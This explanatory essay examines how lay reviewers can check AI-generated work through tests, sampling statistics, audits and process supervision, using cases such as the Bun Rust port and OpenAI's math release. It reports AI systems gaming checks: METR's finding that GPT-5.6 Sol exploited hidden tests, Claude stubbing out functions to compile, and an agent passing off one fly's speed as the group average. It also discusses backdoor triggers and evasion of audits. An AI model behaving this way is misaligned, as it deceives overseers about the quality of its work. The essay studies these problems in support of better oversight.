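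This check can expose a pattern that arose by chance in one quarter's data, but it doesn't show why a pattern persists. If something other than the reminders made one group owe less this quarter, it may do so again.

### Tests written before the work

An acceptance test is a pass-or-fail requirement for the finished work, set in advance. The director might require that every tenancy active on the first day of the quarter appear exactly once, that a tenant who has paid in full show no arrears, and that the system list every exclusion with a reason. Writing these tests takes more knowledge than opening a citation does, but it is mostly knowledge of housing. The requirement about exclusions would have alerted her to the 390 missing records even if nobody had thought to count.

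The tests should come from the specification, not the finished code. Mughal and Bilal illustrate test oracles with a function that identifies leap years. The year 1900 was not a leap year, but a faulty function might return "true" for it. If an AI system writes tests by reading that function, it may record "true" as the expected answer, and the test will pass despite the fault. Tests written this way detect later changes to a program but miss the bugs it already has.

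The director can check her tests by entering one tenancy in the file twice. If the file still passes every test, the test for duplicates does not work. Researchers could do more of this too, since the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed usually judged a test by how closely it resembled a known one, not by whether it caught planted faults. An acceptance test does not protect against a problem that its author did not think of.

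### What experienced developers do

Even skilled reviewers take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise AI agents that plan and carry out programming tasks. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent work.

Some developers reviewing an agent's work read its plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The developers skimmed summaries, explanations and file lists for anything odd, and they tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and told the interviewer, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

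Relying on test results is reasonable if the tests are good. One participant argued that developers could ignore the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests covered everything the customer wanted. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed. This provides a second analysis, but nothing ensures that it is independent of the first. Reading the plan is the weakest of these habits, because an agent can depart from its plan.

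Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors got past these developers. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' company, most tasks were small, and the interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered earlier agents than today's. Still, these developers could read code, and some deferred to the agent where they knew least. The director knows too little about the analysis to do anything but defer, unless she has checks of a different kind.

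Those checks take little effort to repeat. Developers complained that they had to review the code again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else. The director can rerun her ten tenancies, the shuffle and the acceptance tests on each new version.

### An error that passes every check

Even if the 12% passes all these checks, it may still be wrong, because the charity sent reminders only to tenants with a mobile phone. Those tenants may be younger than the others, or more likely to be in work. Suppose they already owed £220 on average in the quarter before the first reminder, while tenants without a mobile owed £250. Then the 12% is a difference between the two groups that existed before the reminders, and the reminders achieved nothing.

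| Check | Why the 12% passes |
|---|---|
| Cited sources | The studies are real, and reminders did work elsewhere |
| Totals and counts | Every tenancy is in the data |
| Ten tenancies by hand | The tenants did owe those amounts |
| Shuffled reminders | Shuffling breaks the link with phones as well as with reminders, so the gap vanishes either way |
| Planted 5% effect | The colleague plants it at random, so phones do not interfere |
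| Second analysis | The second analyst compares the same two groups |
| Next quarter's arrears | The two kinds of tenant still differ |
| Acceptance tests | No requirement covers how the charity chose whom to remind |

If the charity paid to extend the scheme, perhaps with automated calls to landlines, the remaining tenants would still owe £250. The director would find this out only after spending the money.

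The director could have found this out sooner, since her staff know which tenants received the reminders and the ledger shows the previous quarter's arrears. But she has no particular reason to connect these facts. Someone trained in study design would ask early on how tenants ended up in each group, then compare the groups' arrears from before the reminders began.

The AI system might help the director make the connection. Hom asks AI tools what they have assumed and what they are unsure about, and a good answer here would include the assumption that the two groups were otherwise alike. But the system may have been given only the ledger and no information about the phones. And if it lists a dozen assumptions, the director still has to recognise that her decision depends on this one.

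## When does judging results catch real failures?

The 12% figure passed the director's checks because none of them examined how the charity had chosen whom to remind. But people judge work by its results every day, and this often works. A driver who knows nothing about engines soon finds out whether the garage has fixed his car.

A reviewer can rely on results when she finds out in time whether the work succeeded, when a failure would show up in what she measures, when the result reflects the work rather than luck, and when she has seen enough cases. It also helps a great deal if she can undo errors and if nobody has trained or tuned the system to pass her check, but few real jobs meet all six conditions.

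### Learning the truth in time

The director can check a forecast of next quarter's arrears in three months, so she will soon notice if the system forecasts badly. Waiting is not always enough. Suppose the charity uses an AI system to screen applicants for tenancies. After a year the director knows which accepted applicants paid their rent, but not how the rejected ones would have paid. If the system turns away reliable tenants, her records won't show it. She could find out by accepting a few rejected applicants at random, probably at the cost of some unpaid rent.

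Late results can also leave the reviewer with outdated evidence. If outcomes take two years to appear and the vendor replaces its model every six months, that evidence always describes a model four versions old.

How much she can safely learn from failures depends on whether she can undo them. The charity can apologize for a text message sent to the wrong tenant, so it can start with 200 tenants and correct its mistakes as it goes. With an eviction, a family has already lost its home by the time a complaint reveals that the system was wrong.

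### Failures that the measurement misses

Fuzz testing requires almost no knowledge of how a program works, because the tester only feeds the program random input and checks whether it crashes or hangs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) used fuzzing to compare the current human-written versions of ten Linux utilities with new versions that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote from the utilities' manuals. The AI-written versions were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but more hangs, such as endless loops.

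That is a good result for the kinds of failure that fuzzing detects. One of the ten utilities was grep, which finds the lines in a text that match a pattern. A version of grep that silently skipped one matching line in a thousand would neither crash nor hang, so it would get a perfect fuzzing score. Before relying on a clean result, a reviewer should ask which failures would have changed it.

### Good results from bad decisions

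Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told students about a physician who decided to go ahead with a heart bypass for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. Students rated the physician's thinking as better when the operation succeeded, although he knew the same things in both versions. When asked, they tended to agree that outcomes should not count.

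The students already had all the information the physician had, so they learned nothing more about his reasoning from the outcome. A reviewer who cannot follow the reasoning does learn from outcomes, but a single outcome is weak evidence. Suppose a good system gets 90% of cases right and a poor one 70%, and she thinks she is equally likely to have either. One correct result multiplies the odds that hers is the good one by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, which raises her confidence from 50% to 56%. She would need twelve correct results in a row to reach 95%. A wrong result is more informative, since a single one at the start would lower her confidence to 25%.

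Something other than the work can also cause the results, such as a rise in housing benefit in the same month that the charity extends its reminders.

### How many clean cases are enough

If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% when p exceeds about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 5%. After n cases without a failure, 3/n is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

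| Cases checked, with no failures | Failure rate that she can rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 30 | above 10% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

If the director checks ten tenancies by hand and all ten are correct, a quarter of the records could still be wrong. (For ten cases 3/n is a little too high, and the table gives the exact figure.) To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. If she finds one failure, she needs about 4,700 cases in all.

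The formula assumes that the reviewer draws cases at random from the work the system will do, that the system does not change, and that she notices every failure. She would learn very little about hard cases from checking 3,000 easy ones. If she notices only 60% of failures, she needs 5,000 clean cases instead of 3,000.

### A system that has learned to pass

Even an imperfect check is useful against ordinary mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, a check that catches 60% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones lets through 40 bad outputs and 855 good ones. Of the outputs that pass, 4.5% are bad, compared with 10% before the check.

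Now suppose the developer has trained the system against this check or a similar one. The system still produces 100 bad outputs, but the check catches only 10% of them because the system has learned to produce bad outputs that pass.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Check catches 60% of bad outputs | Check catches 10% of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs that pass | 40 | 90 |
| Good outputs that pass | 855 | 855 |
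| Outputs rejected | 105 | 55 |
| Share of passed outputs that are bad | 4.5% | 9.5% |

The check now catches very few failures, and most of the outputs it rejects are good. A manager who sees rejections fall from 105 to 55 might well conclude that the system has improved.

Bad work can get past a check through repeated attempts, even without any training. Suppose a task is beyond the system, so every attempt is bad, and each has a 40% chance of passing the check. If the attempts are independent, a user who keeps asking for another version until one passes has a 92% chance of getting a bad version that passes within five attempts. She can protect herself by holding back a few checks and running them only on the version she means to accept.

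### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and he was tired of the crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised its translation into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do this by hand. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in reporting a success.

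The translation added about a million lines, far more than one person could read closely in that time. Sumner compared much of the new code with the old and had separate copies of Claude look for faults, but he also needed Bun's test suite. The suite suited the job unusually well. The team already used it on the Zig version, and they had written it in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system it made 1,386,826 comparisons. It included tests for memory leaks, a check that Bun picks up 100 successive edits to a web project, and stress tests that start about 10,000 processes.

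Sumner did not skip or delete any tests, confirmed that they were running, and merged the new code only when they all passed on all six platforms. Along the way, at least one test failed because of an improvement. It was written to require an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less of the relevant memory and read the file successfully.

Sumner could also check most of the new program's behavior against the old program, since the two were supposed to do the same things. The speed of the rewrite probably helped, because the original had less time to change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes rewrites planned for nine months that take 18 or more because developers keep adding features to the original.

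By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version of Bun and broke in the Rust one. The team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, a safety check also did some necessary work. Rust removes that type of check from the released program, so a feature for web developers broke there but still worked in the developers' own debugging version. Another mistake cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. A third made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

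The rule about clean cases does not apply to those 1.4 million comparisons, because developers wrote them for situations they had thought of, and users run into others. If the rule did apply, it would put the failure rate below one in 460,000. The team has since run random input through the parts of Bun that read files and code 100 billion times. That led to around 15 more fixes, some of which may be for faults that existed before the translation.

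Bun also met the condition about undoing errors. The new code went first to people who had chosen a preview version, while everyone else could stay on the last Zig release. Anthropic shipped it inside Claude Code in June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the new version but doesn't show how many things broke.

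Judging results is less reliable when the AI learns to pass the check without doing the work, and this happened to some extent with Sumner. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the instructions.

The port is good evidence that tests can replace much of the review when software moves from one language to another. It is weaker evidence about new software, which has no older version to compare with. Sumner had also written the original and could often see why a test had failed, so he was not a lay reviewer. The 19 regressions are only those that the people who made the port knew about less than two months after merging it.

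### Proofs that a computer has checked

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and released 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a review published four days after the release, reports that 42% of the manuscripts have a complete Lean proof.

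For that 42%, a person still has to compare the formal statement with what mathematicians meant, and the difficulty varies a good deal. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long, which a number theorist can read quickly, and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging in the statement, and somebody outside OpenAI has replicated the check.

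Some formal claims have gaps that are harder to notice. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that write formal claims about programs and prove them in a system called K. Some agents proved a claim about a loop only for inputs of zero or less. The proof was valid, but it didn't cover any positive inputs. In another case, the specification's definition of white space included only four of the 29 characters that Python counts as white space.

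Zhai and colleagues also prepared 12 pairs of packages. Each pair had one sound package and one with a defect, and all 24 packages passed their formal proofs. One of the defective packages contained a rule that bypassed the faulty code and supplied the required result. An AI auditor found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 76%.

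Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. The errors found by then were of a more familiar kind. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction. OpenAI revised 14 more. It credits its own audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but *Scientific American* credited experts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

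Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI itself wrote about an earlier set of research problems that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

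Expert review has been slow, partly because experts cannot always follow the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. At the end of October, 719 manuscripts remained, and fewer than half had a main result verified in Lean (Bañuelos, *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, 2026).

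Mathematicians have meanwhile started to build on the results. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had simplified his own work. He also said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. The proof had still not been checked in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relayed the interview. Leech and colleagues mention another manuscript, on a version of a problem posed by David Hilbert, that depends on two further unconfirmed results from the same release. An error in either result could spread as the sign error did.

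A separate difficulty arose with the proof OpenAI released in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the Lean code states the problem correctly, the theorem holds whichever proof the paper contains. But mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true are studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

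A track record is also hard to build from successes alone. The 372 results come from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Mathematicians could use those failures, and a count of claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong, to estimate how far to trust the next unchecked proof. OpenAI has also become more cautious about what it vouches for. It took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and Lean proofs in an earlier and much smaller release, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It now calls the 722 manuscripts raw research data and warns that some of the unformalised results may have faults.

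Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That seems right, because reviewers could have spent their first weeks comparing statements, a job they can finish, before turning to several hundred proofs that someone has to read in full.

### Rare disasters and slow harms

Suppose an AI system checks the designs of small dams, and the public will accept one collapse per 10,000 dams. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 30,000 dams that had stood for their whole working lives. Nobody will have that evidence in time to decide whether to use the system.

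A short record barely helps a reviewer tell a safe system from a dangerous one. If one system causes a disaster once in 1,000 years on average and another once in 100 years, the safer system has a 99% chance of getting through its first decade without a disaster, and the other has a 90% chance. Ten years without a disaster multiply the odds that the reviewer has the safer system by only 1.1. Outcome bias makes this worse, because each year without a disaster feels like further proof that the original decision was sound.

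The economist Christian Catalini, who co-wrote *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compares unverified AI output to a debt that builds up unseen and eventually comes due. Catalini's example, Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI*, was the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated systems in financial markets failed in ways people did not fully understand at the time.

Organisations can get more evidence by counting near misses. If a hospital catches 100 wrong doses at the bedside for every one that harms a patient, it can detect a change in near misses long before a change in harm. This works only if the AI system's worst errors come with the same warnings as human ones. A system that fails in a new way might harm a patient without any near misses first.

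When harms are slow to appear, several of the conditions for judging results fail at once. Suppose an AI system plans reading lessons for seven-year-olds. Test scores rise in the first year, but the lessons bore the children, and at fifteen they read less than they otherwise would have. By then the school has taught eight more year groups in the same way, the vendor has replaced the model many times, and phones, friends and other teachers have affected how much these teenagers read. A trial that assigned schools to the system at random could separate its effect from these other influences, but it would still take eight years. First-year scores would be a good reason to stop using the system if they were poor, but a much weaker reason to keep it if they were good.

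## When must someone still inspect the method?

Good first-year test scores can mislead a school when harm has not appeared yet. A result that is correct today can also come from unreliable work.

### Right answers from bad work

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case from a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well AI agents do ordinary lab work. The lab had filmed fruit flies while a light switched on and off, and an agent had to work out how the light changed their speed. The lab normally averages each fly's speed with the light on and with it off, then averages across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin of error, and the researchers at first thought it had succeeded.

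Inspecting the steps showed that the agent had measured one fly and used its speed for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose the light speeds up individual flies by between 0 and 4 millimetres a second, and by 2 on average. An agent that measures one fly will be about right for some batches and badly wrong for others. More known-answer tests would probably expose this, since the agent would not be lucky every time. But a scientist who publishes the figure is also making a claim about flies in general, which a measurement of one fly cannot support, however close its increase is to the average.

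Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the front legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. Someone who knows how flies walk can check this without reading any code. But the plot does not reveal every error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

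Passi and Singh distinguish an agent's "working" from a method. A method is an agreed and often validated way to do a task, which lets other people trust, repeat or dispute the result. An agent's working is whatever it did this time, including shortcuts and improvised steps. The working may follow a sound method, but somebody has to compare the two to find out, and the housing director could not do that.

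Reading through the steps an AI took is also laborious. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east.

A reviewer can avoid some of this by prescribing the method in advance. When the laboratory team debated how much to put in the agent's instructions, one researcher worried that detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into the test. That matters when measuring an agent's ability, but not when someone only wants the work done properly. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions, although the detailed ones cost more to run. However, a lay reviewer would need to know the method before she could prescribe it.

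### Solving the task or beating the test

The agent in the fly experiment took a shortcut and got lucky. A system can also meet a measured target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. It does not measure how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different estimates, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

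| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work with code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, though it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

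A model can pass a task by solving it or by cheating, so METR could not interpret the passes without finding out how the model had obtained them. Even then, excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had supplied some of those scores and reviewed METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

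METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was easy to see. If a later model cheats less, it may have become more honest or better at hiding its cheating. METR says a conventional test before release cannot determine which, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Inspecting the method therefore matters most when a system has some ability to beat the test, which is also when inspection becomes harder.

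### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model. They can reward it for the final answer (outcome supervision) or for each step of the reasoning (process supervision). Suppose a model is asked how many buns are in two bags of two, and it adds the numbers instead of multiplying them. Outcome supervision rewards it because four is the right answer, but the same reasoning gives five buns for three bags of two, when there are six.

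In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers (outcome feedback) with feedback on reasoning steps (process feedback). They counted wrong final answers separately from reasoning mistakes. Outcome feedback achieved few wrong answers with less labelling, but process feedback, or something that approximated it, helped to keep reasoning mistakes low. They generally recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. They also note that in education, people may want the reasoning itself.

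Lightman and colleagues found a stronger advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained models to score solutions to mathematics problems, using 1 to 200 sample solutions per problem. Models trained on judgements of each step did better than those trained on outcomes at every data set size. Checking only final answers rewards solutions that are right by accident. The researchers thought their problem set might exaggerate this weakness, so they also ran a comparison using a large model instead of an answer key to judge outcomes, and process supervision still did better.

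Human experts wrote the early step labels, a process that *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as costly, slow and hard to scale. One substitute is Math-Shepherd, in which the model finishes the problem several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. This needs no expert, but it goes back to judging the step by its outcomes. A wrong step can score well if the model usually recovers from it, and the developer still has to know the answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. This avoids both weaknesses, but only for training problems that somebody can express formally.

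Supervising steps has other limits. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), models that score steps typically fail to generalise to mathematics harder than that in two standard problem sets. Many developers have trained models on tasks where a program can check the final answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits this approach with replacing learned graders, which are opaque and can be fooled, and warns that learned step-checkers bring back the same weaknesses. It adds that when an agent carries out a practical task, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate that from the outcome. But models can also game the programs that check their work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it gained access to METR's hidden tests.

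In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, argued more broadly for supervising the process. For some tasks, such as forecasts over several decades, policy decisions and theoretical research, outcomes are hard or impossible to collect, so people's trust in a result must rest on the reasoning behind it. Engineers had not watched many similar telescopes unfold, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan.

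Stuhlmüller and Byun's other argument concerned gaming. A developer cannot write down everything she wants, so she optimises a proxy. They expect that a sufficiently capable system will eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if it can score better that way than by doing the task.

One proposal is to break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements would help her, a person might first specify the supplement and the benefit she means, then collect studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on people like her, discard the poor ones, and summarise the rest. A layperson can judge several of these steps, such as whether the people in a study resembled her. This is also a form of audit relocation, since it moves the check to small pieces of work that she can understand. It helps less when the difficulty lies in a piece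 she cannot judge, such as whether a trial was badly biased.

Stuhlmüller and Byun did not claim that this approach would win. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and models trained end to end replaced them. One commenter on the Ought post thought people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome.

The worry about gaming has held up well. There is less evidence that supervising steps is a general solution, since it works best in mathematics, where answers and proofs are unusually easy to check. Forecasting and policy, the tasks Stuhlmüller and Byun cared about most, usually have neither an answer key nor a formal language for checking the reasoning.

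### What an outside auditor needs to see

METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but outside auditors of leading AI systems have mostly had "black-box" access, which lets them send inputs and see the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more. "White-box" access lets them examine a model's internal numbers and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access lets them see how the developer built it, including the training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

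One argument for inspecting the method is that nobody can test every input. Some faults appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one message in ten million, an auditor who tests 100,000 ordinary messages has about a 1% chance of seeing it. An auditor with access to the model's internals can use its calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. She can also retrain it slightly to check for harmful abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal.

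Casper and colleagues also worry that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the tested cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog, mathbabe. She uses all the historical data she can get, rather than relying on made-up inputs, to see how a system treated actual people. In her view, an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and the engineers who will fix it should find out where. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find repairable problems. She doesn't mind how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, and she regards most explanations of algorithms as nonsense.

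O'Neil and Casper's team seem to have different kinds of audit in mind. O'Neil's approach suits a system that has already made thousands of similar, well-recorded decisions, where people agree on what counts as harm. If a lender turns down black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances, a regulator can act without knowing which part of the software is responsible, and asking for an explanation first might only delay the remedy.

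Historical data is much less useful for a new model or for a failure that has not happened yet. It would not reveal a rare trigger, or an ability to help with a cyberattack that no past user requested. Casper and colleagues have the better argument in these cases, and when the developer has had a chance to tune the system to the tests. It is harder to say who is right when someone refused a loan is legally entitled to a reason. Figures about other applicants do not explain why she was refused, but looking inside the model may not either, if O'Neil is right about explanations.

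A lay reviewer could not do much with a model's internal numbers. Outside-the-box information would be more useful to her, because much of it is in plain language. The housing charity's analysis was flawed because of how the charity chose whom to remind. One sentence about mobile phones in a description of the data might have been enough to prompt a reviewer to ask about that choice.

### Who has to understand the work?

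The director could hire somebody to inspect the analysis, but she would then have to choose that person and judge their answer. John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) thinks people usually fail when they outsource thinking they could not do themselves. He makes this argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, an essay about AI alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. In the discussion below the essay, he allowed some exceptions, chiefly standardised products. A simple will or mortgage takes little original thought, and other experts can tell when a lawyer or doctor is doing badly even if the client can't. He expects most failures to be mild, and says problems are the default but not certain.

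Jonathan Paulson replied that this argument would also rule out most white-collar work, which consists of outsourced thinking. Such work succeeds because people can often be confident that a result is right without being able to produce it themselves. For example, Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, and the head of Boeing could not design an airliner.

Wentworth answered that a leader needs to be able to do any individual piece of the work, but doesn't need to do all of it. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically could do any piece, and thought Boeing's planes were probably much worse than they could be. He offered little evidence for either claim.

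Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, argued that some products are hard to make but easy to judge. Anyone could see that the Apollo 11 astronauts had landed and come home, so Kennedy could in principle have offered a prize for it without understanding rockets. A client can offer such a prize if she can verify success, define it well enough to reward, and find people who can achieve it. Louis XV could afford to reward whoever produced a smallpox vaccine, but in his day there was no standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

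The argument for judging only the results is strongest when failure would do little harm. A failure on an Apollo mission could do serious harm, so controllers also watched each step. In Paulson's examples, too, someone understands each part of the aircraft, even though the chief executive does not.

Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, paid for a simple app to keep track of his customers. He could see that it was slow and full of bugs, but he could not tell which developers were competent, and he did not have unlimited money to find out. Judging the result was therefore not enough to get him a good app. Someone who uses AI can try again more easily, but she may keep trying until she gets a version whose faults she cannot see.

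Wentworth also warned against outsourcing the plan for checking work. Someone who cannot judge a drawing, for example, may be no better at judging a plan for checking drawings. He thinks that person should learn to draw a little. AI systems that criticise each other's work may help, but somebody still has to decide whether the criticism is right.

An organisation can require that somebody understands everything, even if the person at the top does not need to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes that companies at the frontier of AI should have to demonstrate that somebody does. It quotes an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning Claude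 does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves. The paper points out that a person can approve work without understanding it.

A comprehension audit is like a doctoral oral exam. Independent auditors inside the company choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the people responsible. They call those people to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material. For perhaps 90 minutes, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display things, but not to produce answers.

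At least one person must know each important aspect of the work, though no one has to know them all. The staff must thoroughly understand the design, the software and the process they followed, and know the findings well. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since hardly anyone in the industry can. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the staff have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. The company should not discipline individuals or lower their performance reviews for what they fail to explain.

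The number of audits needed depends on how common poor understanding is. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, so the auditors would also need to choose suspicious cases.

A good question would expose many of the failures described above, although staff can understand their work and still be wrong. A scientist who had to explain how the agent measured the flies' speed would either discover that it had used one fly or admit that she did not know. Such questions might also slow the loss of skill that comes with relying on AI. The main difficulty is finding auditors with a subject expert's technical knowledge and enough time inside the company to learn how it works.

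A smaller organisation could apply the idea without the formal process. Nobody at the housing charity could explain why the AI system compared those two groups of tenants, and that alone is a good reason not to spend the money yet.

### The same model with and without a measured target

Two studies from the summer of 2026 used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to do AI research. In one, people had already decided how to measure success, while in the other the agent had to work out what would count as a good answer, and experts judged its output.

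In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

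The agents did the engineering successfully, debugging the machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. A reviewer who only reran the code would probably have been satisfied.

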